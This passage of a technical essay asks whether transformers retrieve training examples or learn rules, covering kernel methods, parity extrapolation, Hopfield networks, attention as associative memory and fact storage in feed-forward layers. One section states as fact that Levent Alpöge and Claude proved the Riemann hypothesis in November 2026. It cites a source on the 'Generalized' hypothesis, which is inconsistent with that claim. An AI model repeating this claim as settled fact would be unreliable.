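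The model got every unseen pair right in all three runs with 1,089 waves, but its accuracy was 18.5 percent with 4,225, even though the right wave was still among them. The waves are independent over the whole table, but in a limited sample the irrelevant ones overlap with the relevant one, and the penalty on large weights then weakens the correct solution. More training would not have helped, because the best solution under that penalty was wrong. To learn a rule, a kernel machine needs a kernel that contains the right features and gives them enough weight relative to the others. The Recursive Feature Machine adjusts these weights from the data.

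The approach is also useful beyond arithmetic. *xRFM* (Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) combines it with a tree that divides the data into subsets, so that each subset can have its own features. On a benchmark of ordinary data tables, the combined method had the lowest overall error on the 100 regression datasets, ahead of 31 other methods, and ranked third on the 200 classification datasets. Because such tables rarely follow an exact rule, predicting them accurately is not evidence that the method learned a procedure.

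### Filling shapes and counting ones

*Can neural networks extrapolate?*, by Courtois, Morel and Arias, defends Domingos's view that networks only interpolate between known examples. Its main test is to fill in a shape, given its outline. An exact rule solves this task. A pixel is inside the shape if a line from the left end of its row to the pixel crosses the outline an odd number of times, and outside otherwise.

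After training on 10,000 outlines, a U-Net, a network that processes an image at several scales, was tested on images of the same kind. Its output overlapped the correct shape by 99.80 percent. It also filled some confusing shapes perfectly, but on one considerably more complex shape the overlap dropped to 51 percent. That failure shows that the network had not learned the exact rule, which works equally well for simple and complex shapes. It does not show that gradient descent could never find the rule.

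A second experiment bears on that question. Here the inputs were rows of 128 zeros and ones, and for each position the network had to determine whether the number of ones up to that point was odd or even. This property is called parity. The training set had 10,000 rows, each with exactly 10 ones, out of more than $10^{14}$ possible rows of that kind. The researchers designed the network for the task. It can combine neighboring values in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, using the identity

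$$u + v \bmod 2 = \max(0, u - v) + \max(0, v - u)$$

for values of 0 and 1. The design allowed the network to compute parity, but training still had to find the weights.

With at least eight channels per layer, the network found them. On 100,000 rows with 20 ones, twice as many as in any training example, the error was about $10^{-7}$. A row with 20 ones is new as a whole, but each pairwise step has only four possible inputs, and rows with 10 ones contain all four. The network could therefore handle rows with more ones by reusing steps it had learned on rows with fewer.

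The success depended on the network's architecture. With fewer than eight channels, training found the solution only if the initial weights were very close to it. Widening the filter in one layer prevented the network from reaching the solution. After the researchers added many extra layers, training produced only an approximate solution, with an error of about $10^{-4}$ on rows with 4 ones, $10^{-3}$ on rows with 10 and $10^{-2}$ on rows with 20.

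Courtois and colleagues conclude that networks learn only by similarity and are not guaranteed to extrapolate. The results support the second conclusion well, since small changes in design determined whether the network learned the rule. They are harder to reconcile with the first. If accuracy depended mainly on closeness to the training data, the approximate network should have done best on rows with 10 ones, but it did better on rows with 4. The network that succeeded also used gradient-based training, like the others. Such training can find a general rule when the architecture makes the rule easy to express, but it often finds a less general solution.

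### A new mathematical proof

On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers open since 1859. Alpöge found the proof with Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies it as correct. Nobody had proved the hypothesis before, so Claude cannot have retrieved the proof as a stored answer. Retrieval may still have helped with individual steps, many of which could resemble steps in the training text, and the proof also relies on published results, as Rubinstein notes in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The discovery is consistent with the kernel formulas, since a sum over training examples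 can also describe a model that produces new proofs.

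## In what sense is attention a memory retrieval?

The kernel results describe how training shapes a model. Another argument for the lookup reading concerns what a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, does each time it runs. Its central operation, attention, compares a query with a set of keys and averages the values paired with those keys, giving more weight to values whose keys match the query better. *Hopfield Networks is All You Need* (Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues, 2020) showed that this calculation has the same form as one step of recall in a modern Hopfield network, an associative memory with a much larger capacity than the 1982 original. But one step of recall can return either a stored item or a mixture of many, so the shared form alone doesn't show that attention retrieves anything.

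### Hopfield's network

Hopfield's network has $d$ on-off units, whose states one can write as +1 and −1. To store $M$ patterns $x_1, \dots, x_M$, each a list of $d$ such values, one sets the connection between every two different units $i$ and $j$ to

$$J_{ij} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{\mu=1}^{M} x_{\mu i}\, x_{\mu j}.$$

The connection is positive if the two units agree in most of the patterns. During recall, unit $i$ adds up the signals from the other units, $h_i = \sum_{j \neq i} J_{ij} s_j$, and takes the sign of the total. The energy of a state $s$ is

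$$E(s) = -\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i \neq j} J_{ij}\, s_i s_j.$$

When unit $i$ flips, the energy changes by $2 s_i h_i$, where $s_i$ is its old state and $h_i$ is its signal. A unit flips only if its state and its signal have opposite signs, so every flip lowers the energy. The network has finitely many states, so the flipping has to stop. Dehghani (2026), in *Memory as an Energy Landscape*, points out that this proof requires symmetric connections and one update at a time. If all the units update at once, the network can alternate forever between two states.

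Up to a constant, the energy equals $-\frac{d}{2}\sum_\mu m_\mu^2$, where the overlap $m_\mu$ is the share of units that agree with pattern $\mu$ minus the share that disagree. With 100 units and one stored pattern, a cue with 10 wrong units has an overlap of 0.8 and an energy of −32. The pattern itself has an energy of −50, so lowering the energy corrects the errors. In a simulation with 400 units and 18 patterns, Dehghani reversed 28 percent of the units in one pattern, and the network recovered the pattern completely.

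Every additional pattern adds noise to the signals. In Hopfield's simulations with 100 units, five patterns were almost always stable, but with 15 patterns about half of them drifted to quite different states. Hopfield put the limit at about 0.15 patterns per unit. Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky later found a more precise figure of 0.138, which applies to random patterns in a very large network and allows a few wrong units. If a given pattern has to be exactly stable, the limit is about $d/(2\ln d)$ patterns for $d$ units, so 1,000 units can store about 72 patterns instead of 138.

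Even Hopfield's 1982 network can blend stored patterns. If each unit takes the majority value of three stored patterns, the resulting state has an overlap of 0.5 with each of them and can be stable. Hopfield regarded blending as a fault. In earlier linear memories, a cue made of 0.6 of one stimulus and 0.4 of another produced the same mixture of the two stored responses, which Hopfield called a "generally meaningless mixed output". Given the same cue, the 1982 network would very probably produce the first response.

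### Sharper energy functions

Krotov and Hopfield (2016), in *Dense Associative Memory for Pattern Recognition*, traced the low capacity to the square in the energy. Suppose a network has 100 units and its state equals one of the stored patterns. Its dot product with that pattern is 100, while its dot product with an unrelated random pattern is typically about 10 in either direction. After squaring, these are 10,000 and 100, so a hundred unrelated patterns together contribute as much as the right one. Krotov and Hopfield replaced the square with a general function $F$:

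$$E(s) = -\sum_{\mu=1}^{M} F(x_\mu \cdot s).$$

If $F(x) = x^3$, the right pattern contributes 1,000 times as much as a typical unrelated one. For $F(x) = x^n$, the capacity grows like $d^{\,n-1}$. In *On a model of associative memory with huge storage capacity*, Demircigil, Heusel and colleagues (2017) proved this growth rate for a closely related model and then took $F$ to be the exponential function.

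| Function $F$ | Patterns without errors | For 1,000 units |
|---|---|---|
| $x^2$ (Hopfield's network) | $d/(2\ln d)$ | 72 |
| $x^3$ | $d^2/(6 \ln d)$ | about 24,000 |
| $e^x$ | almost $2^{d/2}$ | about $10^{150}$ |

With the exponential function, updating each unit once is enough to recover a pattern with high probability. In Demircigil and colleagues' proof, the limit for a network of 1,000 units drops from about $10^{150}$ patterns to about $10^{80}$ if the network has to repair cues in which 10 percent of the units are wrong.

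The capacity of the network with the exponential energy is the number of patterns that recall could distinguish, and it doesn't imply that the network compresses them. Computing this energy requires the dot product with each pattern separately, so every pattern has to be available individually. Hopfield's network, by contrast, superimposes all its patterns on the same half a million or so connections, however many patterns it stores.

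Krotov and Hopfield also trained a network of this type to classify handwritten digits. It started with 2,000 random memories, which training adjusted. With $n = 2$ or 3, the learned memories did not look like digits and acted as features, with several contributing to each answer. With large $n$, they became blurred prototypes of whole digits. Intermediate values of $n$ worked best.

### From the energy to attention

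Gradient-based training requires quantities that vary smoothly, so Ramsauer and colleagues allowed the patterns and the state to be lists of any real numbers. They took the logarithm of the exponential sum and added a term that keeps the state from growing without limit:

$$E(s) = -\frac{1}{\beta}\log \sum_{\mu=1}^{M} e^{\beta\, x_\mu \cdot s} + \frac{1}{2}\|s\|^2 + \text{constant}.$$

The number $\beta$ determines how strongly the best match dominates. The gradient of the first term is $-\sum_\mu p_\mu x_\mu$, with weights

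$$p_\mu = \frac{e^{\beta\, x_\mu \cdot s}}{\sum_\nu e^{\beta\, x_\nu \cdot s}}.$$

These weights are the softmax of the scores $\beta\, x_\mu \cdot s$. The first term of the energy is concave, so it never rises above its tangent at the current state. Replacing it with that tangent gives an upper bound on the energy that touches it at the current state. The bound is lowest at

$$s_{\text{new}} = \sum_{\mu=1}^{M} p_\mu\, x_\mu.$$

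Moving there cannot raise the energy. The same move is also a gradient descent step of size 1.

In a transformer, each token (a word or part of a word) has a vector. Four substitutions turn the update into attention:

1. The stored patterns are the keys, $k_\mu = W_K y_\mu$, where $y_\mu$ is the vector of token $\mu$ and $W_K$ is a learned matrix.
2. The state is the query, $q = W_Q r$, where $r$ is the vector of the token that is being updated.
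3. The sharpness $\beta$ is $1/\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key.
4. Another learned matrix, $W_V$, multiplies the result and turns each key into a value, $v_\mu = W_V k_\mu$.

The output is then

$$\sum_\mu \text{softmax}_\mu\!\left(\frac{q \cdot k_\mu}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right) v_\mu,$$

which is the transformer's formula. If all the keys have the same length, the weights are also those of the Gaussian-weighted average of Nadaraya and Watson, with a width of $1/\sqrt{\beta}$.

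Ramsauer and colleagues proved that the number of random patterns this network can store grows exponentially with the dimension. But for the paper's two worked cases, its formula guarantees only about 7 patterns in 20 dimensions and 11 in 75. These are lower bounds, so the actual capacity may be much higher.

### Blending and retrieving with one formula

If the stored patterns are (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the cue is (0.8, 0.2), their dot products with the cue are 0.8 and 0.2, so the first pattern's weight is $1/(1 + e^{-0.6\beta})$.

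| $\beta$ | After one update | After many updates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.65, 0.35) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| 10 | (0.998, 0.002) | (0.99995, 0.00005) |

At $\beta = 10$, one update practically retrieves the first pattern. At $\beta = 1$, it blends the two, and further updates move the state toward their plain average, whatever the cue. In this example, the average is the only resting state when $\beta$ is below 2, and there is a separate resting state near each pattern when $\beta$ is above 2. With more patterns, there can also be metastable states, which average a group of similar patterns.

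An attention layer runs several attention operations, called heads, in parallel. Training can make a head sharper even though the factor $1/\sqrt{d_k}$ is fixed, because it can lengthen the queries and keys. Doubling the length of both has the same effect as multiplying $\beta$ by four. The formula therefore allows a head to blend for one query and retrieve for another.

### What the match leaves out

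A Hopfield network normally repeats its update until the state settles, whereas an attention layer performs it once. Ramsauer and colleagues argue that one update is usually enough when a pattern is well separated from the others, because the error left after that update shrinks exponentially as the separation grows. Their argument covers the case at $\beta = 10$ but not the case at $\beta = 1$, where a single update and repeated updates lead to different results.

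A larger difference is in how the values are set. In the derivation, each value is a fixed transformation of its key, but in an actual transformer $W_V$ acts directly on the token's vector, and training can set it independently of the keys. Suppose the key (1, 0) has the value (0, 1) and the key (0, 1) has the value (1, 0). At $\beta = 10$, the first update takes the cue (0.8, 0.2) almost exactly to (0, 1), the next takes it almost exactly to (1, 0), and the updates keep alternating between the two. No energy function can decrease at every step of a cycle. Returning a value that differs from the key is still a kind of retrieval, as when someone looks up a phone number by name, but the theorems about settling no longer apply.

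*Stochastic Attention via Langevin Dynamics on the Modern Hopfield Energy* (2026) describes the match as exact for a single head whose keys and values are the same, and infers that every attention head implicitly minimizes the energy. That inference fails for heads with separate value weights, which most heads have. The patterns are also temporary, because a language model computes new keys for each input text.

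### What trained heads do

To find out whether real heads blend or retrieve, Ramsauer and colleagues examined BERT, a language model from 2018. For each head, they counted the smallest number of tokens whose weights add up to 90 percent and took the median over many texts. With inputs of 512 tokens, their four classes are:

| Median number of tokens | Interpretation | Where common |
|---|---|---|
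| More than 256 | Average over very many tokens | First layers |
| 65 to 256 | Large group | Middle layers, especially 3 to 5 |
| 17 to 64 | Medium group | Last layers |
| 16 or fewer | Small group or single token | Middle layers, especially 6 to 8 |

"Hopfield Networks Is All You Need" concludes that most attention heads are in metastable states, averaging over several patterns. For heads that average over very many tokens, it proposes a substitute that takes less computation and whose weights depend only on position. Such a head hardly needs to compare queries with keys, so "retrieval" describes it poorly.

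The lowest class includes heads that spread their weight across 16 tokens as well as heads that pick out one, so its size probably overstates how many heads retrieve single items. The median can also miss heads that usually average but occasionally retrieve sharply. The count describes the weights of a single step, so it doesn't show that a head has reached a resting state.

Ramsauer and colleagues also followed a smaller BERT through training. Heads in the middle layers often switched to the lowest class after about 9,000 to 10,000 steps, as the loss dropped markedly, and then hardly changed. The researchers left open whether the switch was useful or a harmful side effect.

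*Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) reports a census of all 1,024 heads in Mistral-7B, a more recent language model, using 100 texts of 2,048 tokens. Every head needed a sink, a position that takes up attention weight. The census set the sinks aside and sorted the remaining weight by the operation it served, such as reading distant content or passing on information from nearby tokens. For the median head, the leading operation accounted for less than a quarter of this weight. Reading distant content was the leading operation for nearly half the heads. The census complements the BERT analysis, which measured how many tokens a head averages, by measuring how mixed a head's operations are. Few heads specialized in retrieval, although many did some retrieval.

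### Removing noise

Averaging can be the right thing for a head to do, rather than a failure to retrieve. *In-context denoising with one-layer transformers* (Smart, Bietti and Sengupta, 2025) studies one such case. Each prompt contained several hundred clean vectors from the same random source, such as points on a sphere, followed by one new vector from that source with noise added. The model had to remove the noise. The clean version of the new vector was generally not in the prompt, so returning a stored vector exactly would usually be wrong.

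The best estimate under squared error is the average of the possible originals, weighted by their probability given the noisy vector $\tilde{x}$. If all originals were equally likely beforehand and the noise is Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$, the probability of an original $x$ is proportional to $e^{-\|x - \tilde{x}\|^2/2\sigma^2}$. When the originals have the same length, this simplifies to $e^{x \cdot \tilde{x}/\sigma^2}$, which gives softmax weights with $\beta = 1/\sigma^2$. Smart and colleagues proved that, for vectors of equal length, one attention step with this $\beta$ approaches the best possible estimate as the number of clean vectors in the prompt grows.

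The two-pattern example shows why averaging works better. If the original was equally likely to be (1, 0) or (0, 1), and noise of variance 1 turned it into (0.8, 0.2), the probability that it was (1, 0) is about 65 percent.

| Answer | Expected squared error |
|---|---|
| One update, (0.65, 0.35) | 0.46 |
| Many updates, (0.5, 0.5) | 0.50 |
| The nearest stored pattern, (1, 0) | 0.71 |

One step is better than exact retrieval because it reflects the uncertainty, and better than many steps because they discard information from the cue. With a noise variance of 0.1, the best estimate is (0.998, 0.002), so averaging and retrieval give nearly the same result.

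Smart and colleagues then trained one-layer transformers on the task from random starting weights, using 16-dimensional vectors from three kinds of source: flat subspaces, spheres and clusters. For all three, the error came close to the theoretical minimum, and the learned matrices were close to multiples of the identity matrix, as predicted. For the flat subspaces, the predicted product of the two multiples was 1/3, and training a version without softmax gave 0.327. For the clusters, the learned $\beta$ was about 5 instead of the 10 given by the simplest formula, but this had little effect on the error.

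With such weights, the layer performs exactly one gradient step on a Hopfield energy whose memories are the vectors in the prompt. Repeating the step can make the estimate worse, because the state may move to a distant minimum that no longer depends on the query.

The experiments don't show that language models use attention in this way. They involve one head in one layer, and they measure squared error, which is minimized by averaging the possible answers. If only exactly correct answers counted, and the original had to be (1, 0) or (0, 1), the best choice would be (1, 0) rather than an average. The learned weights also meet a symmetry condition that trained language models need not meet. Without it, the step would not be gradient descent on any energy.

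### Changing attention to fit the theory

Softmax gives every pattern some weight, so the continuous network never returns a stored pattern exactly. In *Sparse and Structured Hopfield Networks*, Santos, Niculae and colleagues (2024) replaced softmax with functions that can assign a weight of zero. With one of these, sparsemax, a single update returns a pattern exactly if its dot product with the cue exceeds every other pattern's by at least $1/\beta$. For stored patterns (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the cue (0.8, 0.2), the dot products differ by 0.6. At $\beta = 2$ the required gap is 0.5, so sparsemax returns (1, 0), while softmax returns about (0.77, 0.23). Santos and colleagues proved that the capacity remains exponential. Exact retrieval is therefore possible in a layer much like attention, but not with the softmax that transformers normally use.

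In *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer*, Masumura and Taki (2025) restored another missing part, the second set of units that holds the matching scores in a more general modern Hopfield network. Ordinary attention corresponds to the limit in which these units respond instantly. If they respond gradually, each layer's scores become a running average that includes the scores of earlier layers. This change lowered the perplexity of a small GPT-2 language model from 22.87 to 20.70 (lower perplexity means better prediction of text), but the improvement was only 1 to 2 percent in a newer LLaMA-type design. Better predictions are weak evidence that attention is a memory, since other researchers had already reused attention scores across layers for purely technical reasons. Masumura and Taki also leave the weights untied, so the proof that the energy always falls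 doesn't cover their model.

*Revisiting Transformer Layer Parameterization Through Causal Energy Minimization* (Xu, Couturier and colleagues, 2026) identifies the weight restrictions that would make a full multi-head attention layer a gradient step. In each head, the key weights must equal the value weights, and the query weights must equal the output weights, which carry the head's result back into the token's vector. Models with these restrictions trained stably and could match ordinary ones at hundreds of millions of parameters.

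Their energy leaves out the term $\frac{1}{2}\|s\|^2$, so each step adds the weighted average to the token's current vector instead of replacing the vector with that average. Transformers do the same, but it makes the layer less like a memory. Without the quadratic term, a stored pattern is generally not a resting state, and repeated steps would push the vector past it if nothing else limited the vector's length. A layer can therefore minimize an energy without retrieving a stored pattern.

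### Retrieval or weighted averaging?

"Weighted averaging" is the better general description of attention because it applies to every head, however sharp its weights. "Retrieval" fits when one key matches the query far better than the rest, and the Hopfield theorems give the separation between keys needed for one step to suffice. Such cases occur, but they were not the norm in the BERT analysis, and a layer that always retrieved would have done worse in the denoising task.

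Part of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "retrieval". If it means using similarity to decide how much each stored item contributes, all ordinary attention qualifies, and so does the mixed output that Hopfield wanted to avoid. If it means returning a particular item and correcting errors in the cue, as in the 1982 network, the attention formula permits it but does not require it. On the lookup reading, an answer depends on a few similar examples, which requires retrieval in this stronger sense. Establishing that for a given head requires measuring its attention weights, since the equation is the same whether they fall on one token or on five hundred.

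## Does a transformer retrieve from its prompt or from its training data?

When an attention head retrieves a single item, that item comes from the prompt. The lookup reading is about training examples, so it requires a memory in the weights, the only other place a transformer could store them. Researchers have variously described the weights as a memory of training examples, facts or general patterns.

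### A memory that lasts for one prompt

In self-attention, the form of attention that most language models use, the queries, keys and values all come from the same text. In the prompt "My cat's name is Miso. My cat's name is", every token supplies a key and a value, and a head can find "Miso" among them. In the prompt "The capital of France is", the stored patterns are the vectors of those five words. The prompt doesn't contain "Paris", so if the model answers correctly, the answer must have come from its weights.

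The model discards these keys and values once it has finished with the prompt. In *The AI Hippocampus*, a survey of memory in language models, Jia, Li and colleagues (2026) call this temporary store short-term memory and the parameters long-term memory. The Hopfield theorems concern short-term memory. They also hold for a transformer with random, untrained weights, so they can't show that a model looks up its training data. Training affects retrieval from short-term memory only indirectly, by setting the matrices that determine which tokens match.

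A transformer can retrieve from its prompt by copying tokens directly. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) discusses earlier work by Wu and colleagues, who identified a small set of attention heads that copy a needed token from far back in the text. Switching off these heads sharply reduced factual accuracy on long texts, while switching off other heads did not.

### A layer that stores the training set

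Ramsauer and colleagues also designed a separate layer whose memory can hold the training set. Each stored pattern is a training input joined to its correct label. One matrix extracts the input to compare with the query, and another extracts the label for the output. The layer therefore returns an average of the training labels, weighted by how similar each input is to the query, much like the Nadaraya-Watson estimator. In their tests on four drug-design datasets, with the training data as its memory, the layer gave the best results then known on two.

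This is plainly lookup, but an ordinary transformer keeps no such list of training examples. Even in the special layer, the stored patterns match the training examples only if they are kept fixed during training.

### Feed-forward layers as key-value memories

Between its attention layers, a transformer has feed-forward layers, which process each token's vector separately and hold about two thirds of the parameters in a typical model. Leaving out constant terms, a feed-forward layer computes

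$$\text{FF}(x) = \sum_{i} f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i,$$

where $f$ is a function such as ReLU. The formula resembles attention, with $x$ as the query, but the keys $k_i$ and values $v_i$ are now parameters. They stay the same for every prompt, and the weights $f(x \cdot k_i)$ need not add up to one.

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, investigated what activates such keys. They sampled ten of the 4,096 keys in each layer of a 16-layer language model trained on Wikipedia articles. For each key, they found the 25 training passages that activated it most strongly, and a graduate student looked for patterns that occurred in at least three of them.

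Every key had at least one such pattern, and the average was 3.6. In the first nine layers the patterns were mostly superficial, often a shared last word. One key in the fifth layer responded to passages ending in "press", whether the word meant pushing a button or news coverage. Keys in later layers more often responded to a topic or a kind of phrase, such as television shows or a range of times.

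The values were harder to interpret. Geva and colleagues converted each value into a ranking of possible next words, then compared its top word with the word that followed whichever passage most strongly activated the corresponding key. The two almost never matched in the first ten layers. Agreement rose to 3.5 percent in later layers, still low but far above the 0.0004 percent expected by chance.

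These cells mostly store general patterns. A key that responds to many passages about television, for example, does not store any one of them. The layer also usually combines many cells rather than looking up a single one. A typical input activated hundreds of cells, and in at least 68 percent of cases the layer's top word differed from the top word of every cell in it. In the remaining cases, the word was often a very common one, such as "the" or "of", or the input was very short. Geva and colleagues suggest that individual cells may store ready-made answers for very common patterns.

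Looking only at the passages that activate a key most strongly can make the key seem more selective than it is. *MemoryLLM* (2026) makes the related criticism that such analyses depend on searching large amounts of text afterward and on input vectors that earlier layers have mixed with their context.

Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, repeated the analysis on newer models, including Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. They compared the cells with the features found by sparse autoencoders, separate networks trained to break a model's activations into simpler parts. The two did about equally well. One test used classifiers to detect properties of a text, such as its sentiment, from the activations. For Llama 3.1, the classifiers scored 0.876 with the cells and 0.879 with the autoencoder, but a transformer with random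 weights also reached 0.837, so a high score on this test is weak evidence of a learned memory. Both methods did worse when researchers intervened on features to change the model's behavior than when they only tested whether the features were distinct.

### A linear layer as attention over its training history

Geva and colleagues related the cells they studied to training text only through what activates them. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber, 2022) connects the weights to the training data directly, by extending the perceptron's sum over training inputs to any linear layer inside a deep network.

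Suppose a layer computes $y = Wx$. Changing the weight $W_{ij}$ affects the loss only through output $y_i$, in proportion to input $x_j$, so $\partial L / \partial W_{ij} = (\partial L/\partial y_i)\, x_j$. A gradient step on the training input $x_t$ therefore adds the matrix $e_t x_t^\top$ to the weights, where $e_t = -\epsilon \nabla_y L$ is the error signal that reaches the layer, multiplied by the learning rate. After $T$ inputs,

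$$W = W_0 + \sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t x_t^\top, \qquad Wx = W_0 x + \sum_{t=1}^{T} (x_t \cdot x)\, e_t.$$

The second sum is attention without softmax, with the new input as the query, the past training inputs as the keys, and the error signals as the values. Unlike Domingos's formula for a whole network, this one is exact for steps of any size.

The one-parameter model $wx$ is a small example. With the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) and a learning rate of 0.1, three steps take $w$ from 0 to 1.75, so the output at 10 is 17.5. The dual form divides this output among six stored pairs:

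| Step | Key (training input) | Value (error signal) | Key times query | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 10 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.4 | 20 | 8 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.1 | 10 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.2 | 20 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.05 | 10 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.1 | 20 | 2 |

The keys are training examples, and the values are corrections rather than the examples' answers. These corrections shrink as the model improves. In the later layers of a deep network, each key is what the earlier layers computed from an example when it was used in training, rather than the original example.

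A trained network stores only the total of the sum in its dual form, not the separate terms. Irie and colleagues' remark that nothing is forgotten in the dual form is therefore true only of the written-out sum. In their experiment on handwritten digits, the middle layer had 640,000 weights, while its dual form contained 384,000 pairs of vectors, or about 614 million numbers, so the weights cannot determine all those numbers. They also note that the same layer can be written as attention over other sets of keys and values.

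*MLPs are Hebbians* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that a feed-forward layer, also called a multilayer perceptron (MLP), equals a kernel memory over a set of stored examples. These examples need not come from the training data. The "answers" in the memory are the layer's own outputs, and the proof works for any sufficiently varied set of inputs, so even random vectors that played no part in training can reproduce the layer exactly.

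The dual form of Irie and colleagues is more informative because it uses the actual training record. They tested it by saving every input to every layer during training, then adding up the attention weights for each class of digit. When the network classified a test digit correctly, the class with the highest total was the right one 75 percent of the time in the first layer and 85 percent in the last. The strongest single matches were less reliable, and for one test image of a 6 they included several images of a 0. The network's answer seemed to reflect broad totals more than a few close examples. However, these totals leave out the error signals, so they don't measure how much each class contributed.

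In a second experiment, on forgetting, the network learned to classify pictures of clothing after training on digits, and its accuracy on digits fell from 97 to 45 percent. It now misclassified one image of a 1 as a 3, apparently because the image matched stored inputs from clothing class 3 (dresses). Removing the clothing terms from every layer's sum would restore the old weights exactly, and therefore the old accuracy, but this requires a complete record of training.

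They also tried a small recurrent language model, an older type of network than the transformer. When the model read "Her principal" in an article about a warship, the strongest matches were "Her main", "Her secondary" and "Her primary" in articles about other warships. A similar sentence about the singer Nina Simone was not among them. The match depended on topic as well as wording, as one would expect if the layer's inputs already represent general features of the text.

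### Storing facts in a matrix

Factual recall is where a language model most resembles a lookup table. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, analyze how weights could do it. Give each subject $x$ a random vector $e_x$ of length 1 and each answer $y$ a random vector $u_y$ of length 1. If $f(x)$ is the correct answer for $x$, the matrix

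$$W = \sum_x u_{f(x)}\, e_x^\top$$

stores all the facts at once. Multiplying it by the vector for France gives

$$W e_{\text{France}} = u_{\text{Paris}} + \sum_{x \neq \text{France}} (e_x \cdot e_{\text{France}})\, u_{f(x)}.$$

The first term is the right answer, and the rest is interference from other facts. The model then picks the answer whose vector has the largest dot product with the result.

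Random vectors with many entries are nearly at right angles to each other, so the interference is small. With 1,000 entries per vector and 10,000 facts, Paris scores about 1, and interference typically changes a score by about $\sqrt{10{,}000}/1{,}000 = 0.1$. If the vectors had to be exactly at right angles, the matrix could store only 1,000 facts. Nichani and colleagues proved that, with random vectors, the number of facts can grow almost in proportion to the number of weights, which is the square of the number of entries per vector.

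This matrix has the same structure as the dual form of a linear layer, and a single gradient step on a simple loss produces it. But it stores facts rather than the sentences that stated them, so it has one term linking France to Paris no matter how many training documents mention the connection.

The same kind of matrix can also store statistics about the language, rather than particular sentences, as an associative memory. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) describes one in which each term links a word to a possible next word, weighted by the logarithm of the probability of the next word given the first.

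Feed-forward layers can also store facts in this overlapping way. *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) uses a simpler design for its theory, with three hidden units for each subject-answer pair. This makes each fact easy to find but takes far more units than necessary. In the model that Geva and colleagues examined, a layer that stored one fact per unit could hold only 4,096 facts, although each of its two matrices has about 4.2 million weights.

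Garcia and colleagues showed that a feed-forward layer can store $F$ facts with a number of parameters proportional to $F \log F$. The number of parameters can't grow more slowly than this if each one holds a fixed number of bits, because picking one answer out of $F$ takes about $\log_2 F$ bits, or 20 bits for a million possible answers. The best layer they built by formula needed 6 to 10 times as many parameters as layers trained by gradient descent to store the same facts.

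These results show what weights can store, but not what they learn in training. Nichani and colleagues trained small transformers to pick out a subject and a relation, such as "France" and "capital", from a string of irrelevant tokens and produce the answer. The number of facts the models learned grew in proportion to their number of parameters, and the models could store facts in either attention or feed-forward weights. In a simplified model, training first reached a stage at which the output depended only on the relation. When asked for the capital of France, such a model would name the capital of a random country, which Nichani and colleagues call hallucination. The model therefore learned a general pattern, the kind of answer that fits the question, before it learned individual facts.

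Vural, Bietti and colleagues (2026) found in *Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings* that such efficient storage is harder to learn from long texts. When the relevant token was in a short sequence, a few gradient steps could reach nearly the best possible capacity with nearly the least possible data. With longer sequences, the model needed either more parameters or more data.

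The evidence for full-sized language models is less direct. Jia and colleagues report a study by Lu and colleagues in which the number of facts a model could memorize grew linearly with its size. That agrees with the theory but does not show how the model stores the facts, and Nichani and colleagues leave open to what extent large models use such matrices.

### Changing the stored facts

If a matrix stores facts as a sum, one can edit a fact by adding a term. For example, adding $(u_{\text{Lyon}} - u_{\text{Paris}})\, e_{\text{France}}^\top$ changes the output for France from Paris to Lyon. It also changes the output for any other country in proportion to the dot product of the two countries' vectors, which is typically about 0.03 for vectors with 1,000 entries. These side effects are small for one edit but can add up over thousands.

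Garcia and colleagues avoided this problem by replacing the whole feed-forward layer. They trained a one-layer transformer on text about books and their authors, then swapped in a new layer that stored a revised set of facts, without further training. With 10 percent of the facts changed, the model scored 0.999 on a measure that combines correct new answers, unchanged old ones and correct responses to rephrased questions. AlphaEdit, the best existing editing method they tested, scored 0.550. The swap hardly affected the model's predictions for the rest of the text.

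The experiment is strong evidence that the layer supplied the facts in this model. It is weaker evidence about where other models store facts, because Garcia and colleagues trained the transformer around a fixed layer that already contained the facts.

Researchers have looked for where pretrained models store facts by blocking parts of the network. Jia and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment of this kind, which found that early feed-forward layers add information to the subject's vector and later attention layers extract the requested attribute from it. *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?* (2025) describes "mover heads", which attend to the subject and extract the attribute.

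A head that attends to the prompt can also retrieve information learned in training. By the time it attends to "France", the vector at that position may already contain information about Paris that came from the weights, even if the user never mentioned Paris.

### When both sources contribute

*Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) compared tasks that depend on knowledge stored during training with tasks that depend on the content of the prompt. In all but one of the models tested, different attention heads were important for the two kinds of task.

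In *Context-Gated Associative Retrieval*, Choraria, Gerogiannis and colleagues (2026) propose a model of how the prompt and training data combine. The model scores each stored memory by how well it fits the context and how well it matches the query. A list of countries and capitals in the prompt would raise the scores of all capitals, and the word "France" would then select Paris. They prove that a helpful context lets the memory retrieve the right item even when the query alone would not clearly distinguish it from its competitors.

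Tests on Llama-3-8B showed the same order of events. The context first narrowed the range of relevant memories, and the query then determined which memories within that range were retrieved. The comparison used a simplified version of the theory, so it supports the two-stage description better than the particular mechanism. The memories in this account are again facts or associations such as France–Paris, and the model could have learned each one from many training texts.

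## What happens when a language model does look up its training text?

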